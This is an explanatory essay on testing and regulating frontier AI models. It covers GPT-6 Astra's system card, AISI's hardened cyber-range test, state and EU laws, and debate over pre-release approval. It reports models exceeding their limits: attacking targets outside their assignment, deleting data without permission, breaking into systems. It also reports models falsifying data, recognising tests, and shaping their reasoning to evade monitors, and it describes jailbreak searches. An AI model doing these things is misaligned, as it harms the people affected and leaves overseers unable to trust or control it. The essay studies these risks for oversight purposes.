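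OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, because the benchmark uses flaws that were already public. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and GPT-6 Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one test of self-improvement, the model had to find bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It solved 32 of 41, which was below the threshold for High. The company's next flagship reached it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the rating from the system card OpenAI published on 17 November, less than 11 weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra.

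### Simulated use for GPT-6 Astra

The most direct evidence for the Critical rating came from long laboratory tests in which the model tried to attack real software. OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. It found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and developed working attacks on both. The first browser attack took 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. The model needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official version.

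Irregular, an outside company, was more cautious about how far these skills extend. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The number of helper agents, the time allowed or the choice of targets could explain the difference. OpenAI accepted the more worrying result, which is reasonable when a tester may have failed to bring out a capability.

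OpenAI also tested whether the model would do harm unprompted. It replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had another model look for misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would still produce about 630 such flags.

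The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that a model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, a problem that a related test by OpenAI had missed. In OpenAI's test, the model could cheat on very difficult security problems by attacking one of two planted services, but it never did. AISI placed the model in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to be available by accident. The model made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

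The model's reasoning often included the possibility that AISI's environment was simulated, so the institute does not know whether the model would do the same to real targets. Even so, the two results together show that a count of zero in one situation is weak evidence about others. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card.

Apollo Research, another outside tester, looked for deception and sabotage. In one task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to reason. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

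### Trials with people, and monitoring

The system card relies little on trials with people. OpenAI mentions earlier laboratory uplift studies and says further studies could change the model's High rating in biology. For health, it reports HealthBench scores and simulated conversations about mental health, but no trial with patients or clinicians.

Monitoring plays a much larger part. OpenAI added some of it in response to a failure in which models other than GPT-6 Astra exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in connection with difficult benchmark problems. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. Its internal monitors now cover all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use and can alert staff who can stop it.

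A similar system covers most outside use of the model with tools. It reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause a conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. Because it runs alongside the model, harm can occur before it reacts. In some uses through OpenAI's programming interface, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation automatically.

The model has also become harder to monitor. When researchers told it to control the form or content of its written reasoning, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length examples, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI decided to release it anyway, arguing that it was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. This argument is weak if the model recognises tests, because the evidence that it respects restrictions comes largely from tests, and monitoring is supposed to catch what tests miss.

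### Evidence about the safeguards

Once OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the case for release depended mainly on whether the safeguards would work. Without the additional filters, it refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

Tests of the whole system are more relevant because users interact with the model and its filters together. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and were told which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own testers found some that produced help with attacks, and OpenAI took measures against them. They could see the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which may be why they found more. An outside search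 that finds nothing is therefore limited evidence of safety, unless the developer also reports how often the same testers find weaknesses the developer already knows about.

In biology, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from its filters so that one trick would be less likely to defeat both. But separate training alone does not show how strongly their failures are still correlated.

### The UK institute's network test

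On 1 December 2026, AISI published a more demanding test of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way into a company network whose security design had been reviewed by specialists. Earlier ranges had contained a planted weakness, but this one, called Zero Energy, did not.

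The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Each model's only objective was to gain control of the part of the network used for research, and it worked without human help.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

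These figures come from a news report, Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, whose title refers to the fastest run. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is above about 78%, using the calculation behind the rule of three. The results don't set a similar lower bound for other networks, because all 12 runs used the same one.

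Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is improving quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until April. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and both new models solved it the first time AISI tried them.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists conditions that limit what the result says about real attacks:

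- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary users would meet.
- Automated protection ran on the computers, but no security team or AI system was responding to the attack. An intruder who is active for 15 hours gives a real team many chances to notice.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so they could skip a stage of the attack.
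- One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems.

Most of these conditions made the attack easier, but the last may have made it harder, since intruders often exploit careless users and neglected machines. A human guide, better tools or a larger budget might also have improved the models' results. The test shows that the models can break into a fairly well-protected network on their own, but not how often they would succeed against an organisation that was watching for them.

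AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are most relevant to the condition about attacking a well-protected target given only a general goal, for which evidence from single pieces of software is less useful. AISI published three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two weeks after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the published test was an independent check on the ratings but could not have changed either release. It also did not settle whether the safeguards are strong enough, which is what a release at the Critical level depends on.

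### What the law requires

Laws now require some of the evidence that developers used to publish by choice. The three main sets of rules outside the US federal government compare as follows:

| Rules | Evidence required | Who judges it | Can release be blocked? | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, and a report with each new model | The developer | No approval needed; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
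| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework | The developer, overseen by a new state office | No approval needed; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model evaluations, a risk assessment, and a report to the EU's AI Office | The developer first; the European Commission can run its own evaluation | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code |

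SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. The law lets each developer choose its own thresholds. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, however strict, so it may be able to comply by publishing a weak one and following it.

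California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. A developer's loss of control over a model, for instance, counts under that heading only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agent broke into a government data portal in Australia without injuring anyone, so that incident might not qualify.

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Developers that sign it must set criteria for acceptable risk, judge their models against those criteria before release, and normally bring in independent evaluators. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act's duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever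 is higher. But the developer proposes the risk criteria, and the Commission usually acts after a model is on the market.

The US federal government has relied more on cooperation. It made testing agreements in May 2026, and an executive order in June provided for voluntary evaluations. A voluntary evaluation can warn officials and the developer early about a danger, but it cannot by itself stop a release.

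Also in June, the government took an export-control action on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Export controls are binding rules on who may receive a technology. They can restrict access to a model quickly, but they were not designed to specify which tests a developer should run or which results are good enough.

### Where the evidence is thin

Few of these rules set a pass mark. OpenAI publishes thresholds for some dangerous capabilities, but its system card gives no overall figure for how reliable the safeguards must be at the Critical level. The company also says it will not let its ability to monitor models decline beyond a certain limit, but does not state the limit. Leaving such figures out of the law may make sense, because developers keep retiring tests that have become too easy, and a legal pass mark could soon be out of date. A developer could still commit to a figure before each round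 of testing, as medical researchers do before a trial. Without that commitment, outsiders cannot tell whether a disappointing result would have delayed the release.

Outside testers often have little time. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, with full access for only two. Constantin reports that AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days and ended on 13 November, four days before the release. Apollo ran one task at least 10,000 times, so computing time was probably not the main obstacle. Testers also need time to design realistic situations, investigate odd results and repeat a test after finding a mistake in it, such as the extra access in Zero Energy.

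Testers' access to models also varies. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, received a version of GPT-6 Astra without trained refusals. Apollo could read the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra but not of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare GPT-6 Astra with an older model to see how often each mentioned being tested.

A model can also do harm before release testing is finished, because its developer's staff are already using it. After OpenAI realised that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, it introduced stricter safeguards for internal work and paused work that did not comply, so some of that work must have begun under weaker safeguards. The company now requires the model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. California's law partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of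 the catastrophic risk it poses.

For someone choosing a model for a high-stakes role, the largest gap is in evidence that the model works in that role. The frameworks and laws were written mainly to prevent catastrophes, so they require little evidence that a model can explain a blood test correctly or help a clinician choose a dose. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports HealthBench scores but sets no threshold for them.

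## Should frontier models need approval before release?

The developers of frontier models now judge for themselves whether their evidence justifies a release. Under approval regulation, a regulator would make that decision. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a step such as selling a product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. The definition excludes laws that require tests but let nobody stop a release, such as California's SB 53, and licences that a firm can get without testing anything.

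The US government has considered requiring approval before release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House might want future models released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Encode, an advocacy group. The executive order that followed in June made testing voluntary.

### The case for approval

A regulator usually wants more proof than a firm would, so a firm that needs a licence runs tests it would otherwise skip. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA also asks whether a drug works, but AI policy has concentrated on harm, so regulators have little evidence of benefit to weigh against the harm.

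Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which matters most when tests are inconclusive. With GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI would have had to convince a regulator, as well as its own leaders, that the safeguards were good enough.

A regulator also has the most influence before a product goes on sale, because the company earns nothing from the product until the company complies. AI Now notes that rich technology firms can treat later fines as a routine expense, and that the FDA finds it harder to act once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will review the next one. This would probably also apply to companies that release a new model every few months.

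The think tank Third Way wants mandatory reviews partly because the voluntary system has been erratic. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes how the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. Another company had reported a way around the model's safeguards to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Anthropic suspended access worldwide, and the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

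Sexton proposes that either a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or licensed private verifiers should review each frontier model before release. Decisions to block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. CAISI's budget is $15 million a year, enough for about 75 people at $200,000 each. Sexton wants at least $100 million.

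### Where frontier models fit badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask which conditions make approval regulation possible for drugs, and find that frontier AI lacks several of them. They take no position on whether approval regulation works well for drugs.

Drug approval relies partly on having a clearly defined product. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A frontier model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear how large a change makes it a new product. If the regulator licenses only the original, it may miss a dangerous variant, but if it licenses every variant, many applicants will be companies that know little about the model they have modified.

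Drug reviewers also know roughly what can go wrong. Liver damage, for instance, is a common side effect that they can assess with established tests and statistics. Experts on frontier AI may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be harms no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to make a model misbehave with stress tests of financial firms. The stress tests run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

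A drug's side effects mostly harm the person who takes it, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could harm people who have never used it. These harms can also cross borders, so requiring approval in one country gives limited protection if a laboratory elsewhere can release a similar model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs.

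Risks can also arise before release. Someone can steal an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused. Approval might therefore have to begin before a large training run, or cover the data centre where the training takes place. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a member of Congress sought rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident, which happened during OpenAI's testing.

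Finally, a regulator must be able to enforce its conditions. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Banks get much closer supervision, from more than 60,000 government examiners.

### Which of these problems could shrink

Carpenter and Ezell think some of these conditions could develop. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centres could help regulators detect unreported projects. High costs might also keep developers few enough to supervise, although cheaper training methods would make this less likely.

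Better tests could reduce the uncertainty. Researchers are learning to study a model's internal calculations and to test it in realistic but isolated environments. If researchers agree on standard methods, regulators can compare results between models. Techniques that make a model harder to modify might also make it easier to define the product, but Carpenter and Ezell leave open how well these techniques will work.

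Regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them. The US drug law of 1906 only let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. Congress added a requirement for review before sale in the 1930s and for proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators could similarly use registration and incident reports to learn which risks to measure. The weakness of this approach, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the first serious lesson might come from a catastrophe that is hard to recover from.

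They consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. The lack of indicators has become less serious for cyberattacks since they wrote in 2024, because tests such as the UK institute's simulated company network now give a regulator a fairly direct measure of danger. There is no comparable measure of whether a model will escape its developer's control, especially if it recognises when it is being tested.

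### Politics, incumbents and speech

A government that can block a model's release can also use that power for purposes other than safety. The James Madison Institute warns that officials could demand concessions from developers that can't earn revenue without approval. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that technical decisions inevitably become political once a release needs permission.

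The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares this concern but also criticises the informal system. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but concedes that a process set by Congress would require public reasons and allow appeals. The government restricted Claude Fable 5 without providing either, and relied on verbal evidence to justify the restrictions. Cato and Third Way disagree about mandatory approval, but both want Congress to replace improvised decisions with written rules.

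Requiring approval could also protect the largest companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and survive a delay. AI Now, which is much more sympathetic to regulation, agrees that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition. Requiring approval only above a spending threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it could miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

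The free speech objection is that a model produces text, so requiring a licence could amount to censorship before publication. It would be a strong objection to a regulator that judged a model's political answers. A review limited to whether a model can attack computer networks or help make biological weapons would be easier to defend, but US courts might still have to decide whether it was constitutional.

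### What a delay costs

Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, to show the harm that approval delays can cause. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and according to the essay did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites unnamed experts who estimate that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, and it puts deaths from FDA delays in general at tens of thousands per decade.

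These figures need more support. Thousands of deaths a year from the delay in approving beta blockers would add up to tens of thousands in a decade, so either one class of drug accounts for much of the total or the two estimates are not comparable. Any such estimate depends on how many patients would have taken the drug, how many deaths it would have prevented, and how quickly doctors would have prescribed it without the evidence that the FDA required. A full estimate would also subtract the deaths that review prevented by keeping harmful drugs off the market.

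The essay also cites a figure of 10–15 years for developing a drug, but that covers everything from discovery to registration, including laboratory work and trials, some of which companies would do anyway. The essay is still right that delay does harm, because people die while they wait for a useful drug.

For AI, the loss from delaying a release depends on how much better the new model is than those already available. A patient may have no alternative to a new drug, but most users can keep using last year's model during a review. However, if a regulator holds every new model for three months, the public always uses models that are three months behind. According to the essay, models often last only 10–15 months, and a review as slow as premarket approval of AI devices, which typically takes nearly a year, would use up most of that time.

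The possible harms also have a different shape. A drug's harm usually grows with the number of patients and stops when they stop taking it. A model may do little damage for months and then contribute to one disaster that nobody can reverse. On expected losses alone, a review is worth its delay if

p × d × H > b × t

where p is the probability that releasing the model would lead to a catastrophe, d is the probability that the review would prevent it, H is the loss from the catastrophe, b is the extra benefit the new model brings each month, and t is the length of the delay in months.

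Suppose a new model would add $2 billion of benefit a month, and a three-month review would prevent half of catastrophes. The delay would forgo $6 billion of benefit, so if a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile when p, the probability of a catastrophe without review, is above 1.2%. If poor tests mean the review would prevent only 5% of catastrophes, p has to be above 12%. If the worst outcome is a $1 billion loss, the review costs more than it saves even when that loss is certain. The case for approval is therefore strongest for a short review of extreme risks that testers know how to measure.

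### The bills before Congress

The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, stops short of requiring approval before release. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

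The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that would grow with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each frontier model before or at release. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. The largest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to hire a government-licensed verifier.

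Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier would assess whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the FDA's test for a safe device, but the verifier would not have to apply it to each model before release. It would have to report at least every six months. Developers can release new flagship models faster than that, so a model could be released and replaced between two reports. Sexton likewise criticizes both the bill and the draft Great American AI Act from which it grew because neither requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

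The bill does let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Orders could cover development and internal use as well as release, and would normally extend to modified versions of the model. These powers deal with some of the problems Carpenter and Ezell identified. But the regulator would depend heavily on insiders to learn of a danger, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections.

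In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its thresholds for deaths and damage are similar, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The court would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

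The critics also object to how evaluators would be certified and paid. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override some state safety laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards of its own. Anthropic has said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will revise it.

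The restrictions on Claude Fable 5 showed how suddenly officials can act, which is a reasonable argument for involving a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could generally go to court only after a final order. Hashim also credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But a court that starts without technical expertise and gives no weight to those who have it may be slow to stop a dangerous model.

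The two bills and approval regulation differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear:

| Rule | Who has to prove what | Who decides | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | The developer, that the model is safe enough | The regulator | The model stays unreleased |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, that adequate evidence supports an emergency order | The Secretary, then a court that largely defers | The model can stay available once any provisional order ends |
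| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court, without deference | The model stays available |

### One model under three designs

Suppose a developer has built a model that can break into well-protected computer networks. The developer plans to offer the model to the public as a general assistant, and another company wants to use it in an app that advises people with chest pain.

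If the law requires approval of the model, the developer tests its dangerous capabilities and safeguards, government testers check the results, and a regulator decides once whether the model can be released. The chest-pain company then needs no further approval. If the law requires approval of each high-stakes use, the developer can release the model without approval, but the company has to show the FDA that its app recognises emergencies. A combined system would require a limited safety review of the model, followed by evidence for the app.

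| Failure | Approve the model | Approve each use | Combine both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker uses the model to break into a power company | The review tests for this | Missed, because an attacker does not apply for approval | The safety review tests for this |
| The app tells someone having a heart attack to wait | Missed, because nobody has tested the app | The app's maker tests for this | The app's maker tests for this |
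| The general assistant gives the same advice | Probably missed | Missed, because its developer claims no medical use | Missed unless the safety review includes emergencies |
| The model escapes during internal testing | Missed unless approval starts before internal use | Missed | Missed unless the review starts before internal use |

If the regulator approved only the model, it would have to foresee every use, which AI Now considers potentially intractable. Hospitals could also mistake a licence based on cybersecurity tests for evidence that the model gives good medical advice. Approving only the uses suits the FDA's methods much better, but each company would have to investigate the same underlying model, often without its developer's data.

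The combined system is the most promising because it assigns each question to whoever can best answer it. The developer can test for dangerous capabilities once for everyone who builds on the model. It can also give them notice of updates and pass on documentation, which AI Now regards as the minimum needed to evaluate applications. The app's maker knows its users and can test the deployed configuration with them.

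Congress could keep delays short by limiting the safety review to a few extreme risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and setting a deadline. It would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Automatic release would put the burden of proof back on the government, while an automatic block would let an underfunded agency hold up a model indefinitely. As a compromise, only vetted users could have access until the review is complete, which fits Sexton's proposal to give defenders access first.

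General assistants are the hardest case for this system. The safety review could include a short test of how the assistant handles medical emergencies, but regulators might also want to add tests for many other everyday dangers, and each addition would broaden the review.
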